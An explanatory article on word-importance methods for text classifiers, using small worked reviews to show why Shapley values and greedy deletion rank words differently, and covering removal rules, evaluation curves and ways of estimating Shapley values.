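# Shapley values and greedy deletion: why two rankings of the words in a text can disagree

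## Two ways to rank the words behind a prediction

A text classifier is a program that reads a passage and returns a score, such as how favourable a film review is. Neural classifiers return these scores without reasons, and people who audit or debug them often want to know which words a score depended on. One family of methods tests this by removing some words and running the model again to see how the score changes. Two common ways to rank words from these scores are Shapley values and greedy deletion. Shapley values average a word's effect over every possible set of other words. Greedy deletion removes words one at a time and rescores the remaining words after each removal. The two methods can rank the words differently for the same model and text, even when both calculations are correct.

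A review of three words is enough to show this. The review reads "great, superb, funny". A sentiment model gives it 10 points if "great" or "superb" is present (both together still make 10), plus 4 points if "funny" is present. Three words have eight subsets, with these scores:

| Words left in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| great | 10 |
| superb | 10 |
| funny | 4 |
| great, superb | 10 |
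| great, funny | 14 |
| superb, funny | 14 |
| great, superb, funny | 14 |

Shapley values give "great" and "superb" 5 points each and "funny" 4, so "funny" ranks last. Greedy deletion that starts with the most damaging removal deletes "funny" first, so "funny" ranks first. Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, because the table is complete and exact.

### Scoring the words that remain

The table is an example of a value function, v(S), which gives the model's score for the chosen output when only the words in the set S are left in the input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day, where v(S) is the profit when the group S turns up. For a text, the words replace the employees and the score replaces the profit. As Chen and colleagues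 point out, a machine-learning model needs a complete input, so someone has to decide what it means for a word to be absent before v can be defined. In the review above, an absent word is cut from the text.

A marginal contribution is the change in v when one word is added to a set of other words. It depends on the set, so the same word can have several marginal contributions. "Great" adds 10 points to an empty review or to "funny", but nothing to "superb" or to "superb, funny". "Funny" adds 4 points to any set.

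The leave-one-out score, which many papers call occlusion, is the drop in v when one word is removed from the full text. It is therefore a single marginal contribution, the one a word makes to the set of all the other words. In the review, "funny" scores 4, while "great" and "superb" each score 0 even though they are the two strongest words in the text. They score 0 because they carry the same evidence, so removing either one alone changes little, and in this case nothing. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, make the same point with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective cannot change the model's decision. They raise it as an objection to judging an explanation by whether removing its top word alone flips the decision.

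### Every order, or one path

A word's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the words could be added. Three words can be added in six orders. "Great" comes before "superb" in three of them and adds 10 points each time. In the other three it adds nothing, so its average is 5, and by symmetry "superb" also has 5. "Funny" adds 4 points in every order, so its average is 4. The three values sum to 14, the difference between the score of the full review and the score of an empty one. Shapley values always sum to this difference because the marginal contributions along any single order do.

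Greedy deletion follows a single order, which it builds as it goes. It can run in two directions, and naming the direction used avoids much confusion.

At each step, largest-drop-first removes the word whose removal lowers the score most, and words removed earlier rank higher. Removing "funny" from the full review lowers the score from 14 to 10, while removing either "great" or "superb" leaves it at 14, so "funny" goes first. Removing either of the other two words next leaves the score at 10, and removing the last word lowers it to 0. The ranking is "funny" first, then "great" and "superb" in an arbitrary order.

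Smallest-drop-first removes the least damaging word at each step, and words that survive longer rank higher. The first step is a tie between "great" and "superb", because removing either one causes no drop. If "great" is removed, the remaining text is "superb, funny", where removing "funny" causes a drop of 4 points and removing "superb" a drop of 10. "Funny" is therefore removed next, and the ranking is "superb", "funny", "great". If "superb" is removed first instead, the ranking is "great", "funny", "superb". "Great" and "superb" have exactly the same role in the value function, but they end up at opposite ends of the ranking, and only the tie-breaking rule determines which is at the top.

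### Curves that test a ranking

Any ranking gives an order for removing features, and researchers use that order to test the ranking. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers, deletion and insertion. A deletion curve plots the score as features are removed from the input, most important first. If the ranking is good, the score should drop sharply early, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty or uninformative input and plots the score as features are added in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues worked with pixels, but the same tests work for words.

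For text, the usual summaries of these curves are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined both for a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation is plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if the words it names influenced the model's output. Agreement with human markings measures only plausibility, so *ERASER* added these two measures, which remove words and rerun the model, to test faithfulness.

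Zhou and Shah state the two measures in a word-by-word form. Let N be the full set of L words and T(l) the l words that a ranking places highest. Then:

comprehensiveness = 1/(L+1) × the sum, over l = 0, 1, …, L, of [ v(N) − v(N without T(l)) ]

sufficiency = 1/(L+1) × the sum, over l = 0, 1, …, L, of [ v(N) − v(T(l)) ]

Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the score as words leave in ranked order, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average gap to the full score as words enter in ranked order, and lower is better (the name invites the opposite reading). Each is the full score minus the average height of a curve, the deletion curve for comprehensiveness and the insertion curve for sufficiency. For the three rankings of the review the results are:

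| Method and ranking | Deletion curve | Comprehensiveness | Insertion curve | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: great, superb, funny | 14, 14, 4, 0 | 6 | 0, 10, 10, 14 | 5.5 |
| Largest-drop-first: funny, great, superb | 14, 10, 10, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 4, 14, 14 | 6 |
| Smallest-drop-first: superb, funny, great | 14, 14, 10, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 10, 14, 14 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the Shapley order has higher comprehensiveness than largest-drop-first, even though largest-drop-first makes the most damaging removal at every step. This happens because greedy deletion chooses each removal by its immediate drop. It takes a 4-point drop at the first step, which delays the 10-point drop until the last. The Shapley order first removes a word whose loss changes nothing, then gets the 10-point drop at the second step. Other value functions reverse this result, so it is not a general advantage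 of Shapley values. Even for this review, no single order is best, because the Shapley order has the highest comprehensiveness of all six possible orders, smallest-drop-first has the lowest sufficiency, and no order achieves both.

A comprehensiveness of 0.4 in one paper may not be comparable with 0.4 in another, because papers average the measure differently. Zhou and Shah average over every word, while DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads) and average the results, so the order of words in the bottom half of a ranking has no effect. Comprehensiveness can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing the words ranked most important. DeYoung and colleagues presented the measures as a starting point and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

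### Dividing credit and following a sequence

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. All the rankings of the review are calculated from the same table of scores, so they share the first two choices and differ only in the third.

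*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes leave-one-out scores and Shapley values as weighted sums of the same scores v(S), with weights fixed in advance. For the leave-one-out score of "great", the weight is +1 on the full review, −1 on "superb, funny" and zero on the other six rows of the table. For its Shapley value, all eight rows have non-zero weight. Greedy deletion does not fit this scheme, because the sets it scores at the second step depend on which word it removed at the first.

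A deletion or insertion curve uses even less of the table. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, observe that with n variables a Shapley value combines 2^(n−1) marginal contributions for each variable, while the area under a curve uses just one of them. A Shapley value therefore combines four contributions per word in a three-word text and 524,288 in a twenty-word text. Hama and colleagues conclude that neither measure is wrong when the two disagree, because they have different definitions and interpretations, though each can reasonably serve as a proxy for the other.

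The two rankings suit different purposes. Largest-drop-first suits an editor who may strike one word from the review and wants the score to fall as far as possible, because it ranks "funny" first. Striking "great", which shares the top place in the Shapley ranking, would leave the score at 14. The Shapley ranking is better for seeing which words account for the 14 points, because it divides credit for the score among them. Largest-drop-first would be misleading here, since it puts the two words behind 10 of those points at the bottom. A greedy ranking records how the score changes along one sequence of removals, and the direction of the sequence matters. Smallest-drop-first would suit someone who wants a shorter review that keeps the full score, because it first removes a word without lowering the score, leaving "superb, funny" at 14.

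### Where the methods came from

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) gave a clear early account of word removal in neural text models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label, averaged over the test examples that contained the word. This is a leave-one-out score on a logarithmic scale. They applied it to three recurrent networks, then the standard text models, trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For two of the three, the most important word was "masterpiece". Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", because the review is strongly positive but the word on its own is not.

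Li and colleagues also saw that single words were too small a unit, so they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. Finding the exact set requires trying every combination, which is infeasible for a long text, so they trained a second model to choose the words by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The reward was larger when fewer removals flipped the decision. Like greedy deletion, this method tests the effect of removing words together, but it returns a set of words without ranking them.

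Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Several researchers had already applied them to predictive models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its current form and the name SHAP. Among explanations that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy the three properties Lundberg and Lee asked for. First, the numbers and a constant base value must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input must have the number zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, that feature's number must not fall.

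This theorem is a large part of the method's appeal, but it is easy to overinterpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that the result holds for a value function already chosen and doesn't determine which one to choose. Two analysts can compute exact Shapley values for "great, superb, funny" with the same model and still get different numbers if one cuts the absent words from the text and the other masks them.

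## Choosing what to score and how to remove a word

Before using either method, an analyst has to choose which number to take from the model, which pieces of text to remove, and how to remove them. If a Shapley ranking and a greedy ranking of the same review differ, the cause may be one of these choices and not the methods.

### The score of a classifier

A classifier's final step converts raw numbers called logits, one for each class, into probabilities that sum to 1. The score v(S) can be the probability p of the chosen class, its logit, or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Greedy deletion removes the same words with either probability or log-odds, because each step depends only on the order of the candidate texts' scores, and probability and log-odds always rise and fall together. Shapley values can rank the words differently on the two scales, because they average differences between scores,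 and equal differences in log-odds can be unequal differences in probability.

Take a review made of "fun", "must" and "see". In log-odds, an empty text scores 0, "fun" adds 2 to any text, and "must" and "see" add 5 together but nothing separately. The exact Shapley values are:

| Word | Shapley value in log-odds | Shapley value in probability |
|---|---|---|
| fun | 2.0 | 0.256 |
| must | 2.5 | 0.122 |
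| see | 2.5 | 0.122 |

"Fun" ranks first on the probability scale and last on the other. A probability can't exceed 1, so once "fun" has raised it to 0.88, "must see" can add at most 0.12. On either scale, largest-drop-first deletion removes "must" or "see" first and "fun" second.

A single logit is less reliable as a score, even for greedy deletion. Removing a word can lower the logit of the chosen class but raise its probability if the logits of the other classes fall further.

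In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared three explanation methods on two datasets, using both probabilities and log-odds. The methods ranked in the same order on both scales. This is some evidence that rankings based on averages over many texts don't depend on the scale, but it doesn't show that the words in any one text keep their order.

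### The score of a language model

A language model returns text, so the analyst must first turn its response into a number. One way is to record the response to the full prompt, then compute how probable those exact words are after a reduced prompt. The model gives a probability for each response token given everything before it, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) used this score on eight small models and seven prompts. The score requires token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model that runs locally and harder to get through a vendor's interface.

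The alternative is to let the model answer the reduced prompt and measure how similar the new response is to the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the two responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent the content of each text. An empty prompt also produces a response, so the paper uses that response's score as the baseline instead of assuming a baseline of zero.

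The two scores can disagree about the same prompt. If the original response was "In 1997" and a shortened prompt leads to "The launch was in 1997", the similarity may stay high while the log-probability of the original wording falls a long way. If the analyst scores the full prompt by comparing the original response with itself, the similarity is 1, the maximum, so no word can have a negative leave-one-out score. With log-probability, a word can have a negative score, because removing it can make the original response more likely. In one of the prompts that Shilpika and colleagues gave to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, part of the word "Passage" made the model's own response less likely.

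Regenerating responses also adds randomness, because language models usually sample their words, so the same reduced prompt can score differently on two runs. In a Shapley calculation, the score of each intermediate set appears with a plus sign in some marginal contributions and a minus sign in others. Naudot and colleagues show that if every appearance uses a fresh response, these terms need not cancel, and the values may no longer sum to the difference between the full and empty prompts. Storing one result for each set and reusing it, as they propose, restores the sum, but a second run would store different responses and could produce a different ranking. Greedy deletion requires the same care, because one lucky response at an early step can change which word is removed and therefore every text scored afterwards.

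### Tokens, words and sentences

A ranking of tokens depends on how the model splits the text. Shilpika and colleagues found that, in a prompt with the labels "Sentence" and "Question", "Sentence" scored high in models that keep it whole and lower in gpt-neo, which splits it in two. Removing whole words avoids part of this problem if both rankings are computed this way.

To score a sentence, an analyst can add up the Shapley values of its tokens, or remove whole sentences and compute Shapley values for those. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes both procedures. They can give different results. Suppose a model gives the review "Great. Superb, excellent." 10 points if any of its three words is present. Each word has a Shapley value of 3.3, so addition gives the first sentence 3.3 points and the second 6.7. If the analyst removes whole sentences, each gets 5, because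 either one alone earns all 10 points.

Zafar and colleagues found that, on texts of several sentences, sentence rankings varied less than token rankings, both between repeated runs of a Shapley estimator and between two copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. People also labelled the texts more accurately when they saw highlighted sentences rather than highlighted tokens. But a sentence ranking has fewer items and so fewer ways to vary, and a sentence's score doesn't show which of its words produced it, so sentences aren't the right unit for every purpose.

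### Five removal rules

The removal rule determines what the model receives in place of a missing word. The sentence "The film is not merely good" shows how much can depend on it:

| Rule | Input after removing "merely" | Positions of later words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | "The film is not good" | Move up by one | Intact here, but the meaning reverses |
| Mask token | A placeholder between "not" and "good" | Unchanged | A marked gap |
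| Attention mask | All the words, with "merely" inaccessible to the others | Unchanged | A gap without a placeholder |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros between "not" and "good" | Unchanged | A gap that matches no word |
| Filling in | "not very good", "not only good" and similar versions | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Usually intact, with varying meaning |

**Cutting** a word joins words that were apart. Cutting "merely" leaves "The film is not good". A sentiment model that handles negation will return a much lower score for this, so "merely" gets a high leave-one-out score. The drop comes from the phrase "not good", which was not in the review. In other sentences, cutting leaves a string that is not a sentence.

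**The mask token** is a placeholder used to train BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that learned by guessing hidden words. Replacing a word with the token marks where the word is missing and keeps the other words in position. However, a classifier built on BERT is trained further on labelled texts, which normally contain no placeholders, and many text-generating models have no mask token. Zafar and colleagues substitute the token for unknown words.

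**The attention mask** removes a token inside the network. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, compute each token's representation from the other tokens in proportion to attention weights. Hase and colleagues set the weights on a removed token to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, unlike with cutting.

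**Zero embedding** replaces the token's embedding vector with zeros. The token's position stays in the sequence and other tokens can still attend to it, but the zero vector matches no word from training.

**Filling in** uses a masked language model such as BERT to propose words for the gap, then averages the classifier's output over the proposals, giving likelier ones more weight. The text usually stays grammatical, but the proposals depend on the surrounding words. If the context makes "great" easy to guess, the proposals restore much of its evidence and the score barely falls. This kind of conditional removal can also credit an input that the model ignores, even when the model is linear. Shilpika and colleagues use an exact version for one prompt token at a time, averaging over the whole vocabulary and weighting each token by how well it fits the prompt on both sides of the gap.

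### Texts unlike the training data

All five rules can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete earlier objection to this, which is that when performance drops on such an input, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unusual input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak because, for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change.

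Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output also depends on its random initial weights and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. For example, if a BERT classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, which the model was never trained to score. Every explanation that masks the word still uses the model's score for that input. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what readers take from them.

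To see which removal rules produce the strangest inputs, the researchers trained ten copies each of BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base (a retrained variant of BERT) on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Because they removed the same proportion of tokens under each rule, they attributed differences in accuracy to the rules.

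The mask token and the attention mask were the best rules for removing a word. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.42 for BERT on SST-2, 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and filling in regularly trailed the best rule by more than 10 points.

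The result for filling in is less certain than the others because Hase and colleagues used only one random removal per text. For the other four rules they took a majority vote over ten, but filling in was too slow for that. The words it proposes can also add misleading evidence, which lowers accuracy even if the text looks natural. Cutting is at a disadvantage because it discards information about where the remaining words stood.

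Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Each training batch gets a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, chosen at random. The label stays the same even if the decisive word is gone, but a well-trained model should learn to be less certain when little evidence remains. In the tests on SNLI with BERT, this training raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between rules. Across six datasets, it lowered ordinary test accuracy by about 0.7 points on average. An auditor of a model already in use may be unable to use this remedy, because a ranking from the retrained model explains a different model.

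The retraining also changed the evaluation scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues explain that a set of words that sends the model's confidence close to 0 or 1 is easier to find on unfamiliar inputs. A high comprehensiveness may therefore be due partly to unfamiliar inputs as well as to a good ranking.

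### Searching for the best set

Random search tries many sets of a given size and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues used it, along with several other methods, to optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly, typically with a limit of 1,000 passes through the model. Their parallel local search, the most successful method, starts from ten random sets, swaps words in and out, and accepts a change only if the score improves. They compared these methods with LIME, which scores words by fitting a linear model to the outputs for many randomly reduced texts.

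On BoolQ with ordinary training, comprehensiveness was 72.78 for parallel local search, 55.78 for random search and 52.02 for LIME. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. On SST-2 sentences short enough to check every set of words, it scored 56.28, where the best possible score was 56.29.

A search of this kind can pick a new set for each size, while a ranking must build each larger set by adding to the smaller one. The best pair of words may not contain the best single word, so even the best ranking may score below the search. A high score also doesn't show how the model used the words. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set that preserves the answer can return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. They argue that the search has still met its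 objective, and that anyone who wants to find the digits the model used must define a different one.

### Nearly empty and nearly complete texts

Strange inputs affect Shapley values and greedy deletion at different points. In a Shapley value, each number of other words, from none to n − 1, has the same total weight. For a word in a 20-word text, a quarter of the weight falls on sets of four or fewer other words, so those comparisons involve texts of at most five words. An arbitrary score for the completely empty text does little harm to the ranking, because it enters every word's value with the same weight, −1/n, and shifts all the values equally, but the scores of texts with one or two words left can change the order.

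On a 20-word text, greedy deletion first scores texts of 19 words, then 18, and so on. Largest-drop-first chooses its top five words using texts that still have at least 15 words, so its top ranks depend on fairly natural input. Smallest-drop-first gives its highest ranks to the words it deletes last, and it orders the last five using texts of four words or fewer. Its top ranks therefore depend on strange inputs at least as much as Shapley values do, and the last remaining words may make no sense to a reader. Hase and colleagues tested neither Shapley values nor greedy deletion, so their figures don't show how large these effects are in practice.

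### A word and its place

Even a removal rule that preserves every position mixes a word's effect with the effect of its position. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill et al., 2025) illustrates this with items drawn from a pile. A hat is worth 3 points if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. In the sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove, every Shapley value is zero, because no subset kept in this order has a hat after the bag. *OrdShap* also scores reordered sequences, so the hats and the bag receive credit. It reports each item's average contribution over all positions and, separately, how that contribution changes as the item moves later.

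In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) give each word two shares of credit, one for being present and one for being in its place. They remove a word's place by shuffling its position with those of the other words whose places have been removed. They trained separate networks to detect a repeated symbol at the start of an eight-symbol sequence, in any two adjacent positions, or anywhere. For sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three tasks, giving equal credit to the two 1s and none to the rest. The order-sensitive values showed which networks relied on position.

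How much this matters depends on the task. When Hill and colleagues reordered the sentences of film reviews, the output of a DistilBERT sentiment model (a smaller version of BERT) barely changed. Order within a sentence can matter more. Lu and Datta added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of sentences such as "The movie is good", and BERT's accuracy on the positive ones fell to 85 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when a comma came before the added phrase. A method that can remove punctuation may therefore find a comma important.

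Position alone can also change an output. Lu and Datta put a single symbol in front of sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. For one type of clause, DistilBERT's accuracy in choosing the verb form fell from 92 to 79 per cent. Deleting an early word shifts everything after it, so part of that word's score may come from the shift.

### What to hold equal

Before attributing a disagreement to averaging or greedy choice, an analyst should check that both rankings use the same:

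- model, with the same weights and the same training on reduced texts, if any;
- class or recorded response, on the same scale;
- similarity measure and stored responses, if the score comes from regenerated text;
- unit of removal, and the same procedure for combining tokens into words or sentences;
- fixed parts of the input (Hase and colleagues, for example, never removed the question from a question-and-passage pair);
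- removal rule, including its treatment of positions and, for filling in, the same language model and sampled replacements.

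## Computing Shapley values for words

The score, the unit of text and the removal rule determine the value function v, and v determines a single Shapley value for every word. A program can compute these values exactly for a short text but has to estimate them for a longer one, and the estimates can be noisy enough to change the ranking.

### The formula in two forms

Let N be the set of all n words in the text. In its subset form, the Shapley value of word i is

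φ(i) = the sum, over every set S of words that excludes i, of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and n! is the number of orders of n words. The bracket is a marginal contribution. The fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which the words of S, and no others, come before i: the words of S can come in |S|! orders, and the words after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The ordering form therefore gives the same value as a plain average:

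φ(i) = 1/n! × the sum, over all orders, of [ v(the words before i, with i) − v(the words before i) ]

The review "great, superb, funny" has six orders:

| Order of adding | great | superb | funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, funny | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| great, funny, superb | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| superb, great, funny | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| superb, funny, great | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| funny, great, superb | 10 | 0 | 4 |
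| funny, superb, great | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The subset form gives the same result. With three words, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for the pair. "Great" adds 10 points only to the empty review and to "funny" alone, so its Shapley value is 10/3 + 10/6 = 5.

### Four axioms

Shapley derived this average from conditions that a fair division should satisfy. One condition, efficiency, requires the values to sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the scores of the full and the empty text. For the review this difference is 14, but the leave-one-out scores sum to 4, which leaves 10 points unassigned. Another condition, symmetry, requires equal values for two words that make the same marginal contribution to every set of other words, as "great" and "superb" do. Smallest-drop-first deletion violates symmetry when it puts these two words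 at opposite ends of its ranking.

Under the null player axiom, a word that never changes the score must have a value of zero. The axiom applies to v, not directly to the model, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. When the removal rule is filling in, the axiom can therefore allow a nonzero value for a word that the model ignores.

If a score is the sum of two other scores, additivity requires a word's value for it to be the sum of the word's values for those two. For example, the log-probability of a language model's response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a prompt word's value for the whole response is the sum of its values for the individual tokens.

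Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms.

### Dividends

Dividends show why only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms. The dividend of a set of words, an idea introduced by the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of v that appears only when all the words in the set are present. For a single word, the dividend is the word's score minus the score of the empty text. For a larger set T, it is v(T) minus both the score of the empty text and the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T.

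In the review, "great" and "superb" each have a dividend of 10, and "funny" has a dividend of 4. "Great" and "superb" score 10 together, but their separate dividends sum to 20, so the pair has a dividend of −10. Every other dividend is zero. The score of any version of the review is the sum of the dividends of the sets of words it contains.

Now consider the −10 on its own, as a score that appears only when "great" and "superb" are both present. "Funny" never affects this score, so by the null player axiom it gets zero. The other two words play the same role, so by symmetry they get equal values, and by efficiency these sum to −10. Each therefore gets −5. The same argument applies to every dividend, and additivity allows the results to be summed. "Great" gets 10 − 5 = 5, "superb" gets the same, and "funny" gets 4. In general, if d(T) is the dividend of T:

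φ(i) = the sum, over every set T that contains i, of d(T) / |T|

Any method that satisfies the four axioms must split each dividend equally among the members of its set. Averaging over orders does this because, in each order, the dividend goes to the member that comes last, and each member comes last equally often.

The formula also explains the reversal between log-odds and probability in the review made of "fun", "must" and "see". In log-odds, "fun" has a dividend of 2 and "must see" has a dividend of 5. In probability, these dividends are 0.381 and 0.493, and the upper limit of 1 creates a new dividend of −0.375 for the three words together. Each word's share of this new dividend is −0.125, so the Shapley value is 0.256 for "fun" and 0.122 each for "must" and "see".

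Two words can have a negative dividend without being redundant. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) discusses a film review with the words "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", in which "not" has almost no sentiment of its own. Suppose that "heartwarming" alone scores 6, "not" alone scores 0, and the two together score −6. The pair's dividend is −12, and half of it goes to each word, so "not" gets 0 − 6 = −6 and "heartwarming" gets 6 − 6 = 0. A reader who sees only the final values could conclude that the model ignored "heartwarming".

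### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation scores every subset of the words. A text of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, and each extra word doubles the number. This count assumes that the program stores each score for reuse. Naudot and colleagues point out that without storage, the program would score two texts for every marginal contribution, about 21 million in total.

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining a sentence pair with 200 reduced texts took about two seconds, using a BERT classifier on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, exact values would take about three hours for 20 words and four months for 30. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth for every value function.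 Analysts therefore usually estimate Shapley values for neural text models.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling applies the ordering form to a random selection of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the words.
2. Start from the empty text and add the words in that order, scoring the text after each addition.
3. Credit each word with the change in score when it was added.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each word's credits.

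Each order requires about n scores, so 25 orders of a 20-word text need roughly 500. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many runs, and they satisfy efficiency exactly.

A single run can still produce the wrong ranking. In the three-word review, "great" adds 10 points in about half the sampled orders and nothing in the rest. With 25 orders, the estimate for "great" or "superb" falls below 4 in 23 per cent of runs, and "funny" is then wrongly ranked above that word. With 100 orders, this happens in about 3.5 per cent of runs.

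Following each random order with its reverse is a simple way to improve the estimate. If "great" comes before "superb" in one order, it comes after "superb" in the other, so averaging over one such pair of orders gives exactly 5, 5 and 4. Pairing orders this way removes the noise from every dividend shared by two words and leaves only the noise from larger sets. Chen and colleagues call this antithetic sampling and cite evidence that it performs nearly as well as more complex schemes.

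A program can also sample separately for each word and take more samples for the words whose contributions vary most. It then can't reuse scores between words, and the estimated values no longer add up exactly. In tests by Chen and colleagues on tree models of tabular data, this adaptive approach did best with 280 features, while a paired version of KernelSHAP did best with 10 and 79. A long text may resemble the 280-feature case, since many of its words have little effect, but they didn't test text.

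### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the additive model, with one number per word and a constant, that best matches the scores of the reduced texts. The procedure is:

1. Draw random sets of words, choosing each set S with a probability proportional to (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ], where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.
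2. Score the text that each set leaves.
3. Fit the additive model by least squares, requiring it to match the scores of the empty and full texts exactly.
4. Take the fitted number for each word as its estimated Shapley value.

With all the subsets and these weights, the fitted numbers are the exact Shapley values. For the review, the six intermediate subsets have equal weights, and the best fit is 5 for "great", 5 for "superb" and 4 for "funny". The fit is poor, because it predicts 5 for "great" alone and 9 for "great, funny", where the true scores are 10 and 14. No additive model can represent the redundancy between "great" and "superb". Shapley values are the best additive summary under this weighting.

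The weighting favours very small and very large sets. For 20 words, about 30 per cent of the draws leave either one word or 19, so the regression can depend heavily on how the model treats nearly empty text. With too few draws, the regression also can't separate the effects of the words. For example, 25 reduced texts aren't enough to determine independent values for 100 tokens.

### Grouping words in a tree

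Another way to save work is to restrict which words can be present together. A program arranges the text in a tree, for example with sentences at the top, then phrases, then words. It divides the score among the largest parts, then each part's share among the smaller parts inside it. The result is the Owen value, which averages marginal contributions only over the orders that keep the words of each group together.

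The partition explainer in the SHAP library works this way, using a tree that splits each group in two. When it compares the two halves of a group, every other branch is either entirely present or entirely absent. With a balanced tree, the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the number of words, so a 20-word text requires hundreds of scores rather than a million.

The tree affects the values as well as the amount of computation. In the review "Great. Superb, excellent.", the three words have equal Shapley values, but if the tree splits the text at the full stop, "great" gets 5 and the other two words get 2.5 each. "Great" ranks first only because it has a sentence to itself. One advantage of the tree is that the values of the words in each sentence sum to the sentence's value.

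### Looking only at nearby words

Chen, Song and colleagues assume that distant words usually interact weakly. L-Shapley of order k calculates a word's Shapley value from only the words within k positions of it, with the rest of the text absent. It needs 2^(2k) scores per word, or four when k is 1. C-Shapley scores only unbroken runs of words. To evaluate "not", it scores "not heartwarming" but skips "It not heartwarming", which would rarely appear in a model's training data. Its number of scores per word grows with k² instead of exponentially.

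Both methods have error bounds, which are small if a word is nearly independent of the distant words given the nearby ones, whether or not the model's output is also known. C-Shapley corresponds to the Myerson value, an older solution from game theory for players who can cooperate only through a network. The Myerson value is the unique fair division if the score of separated fragments together is the sum of their individual scores, but redundancy between distant words breaks that condition.

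Naudot and colleagues describe a sliding-window method that calculates Shapley values inside a short window while keeping every word outside it in the text. It then averages each word's values across all the windows that contain it. A window of one word gives the leave-one-out score, and a window as long as the text gives the exact Shapley value.

These shortcuts can disagree completely. Suppose the three-word review reads "great, funny, superb" and the model ignores word order:

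| Method | great | funny | superb | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| L-Shapley, order 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Sliding window, two words | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

L-Shapley never includes both "great" and "superb" when it scores either word, so each gets the full 10 points. The sliding window always keeps one when it removes the other, so both get zero and "funny" ranks first.

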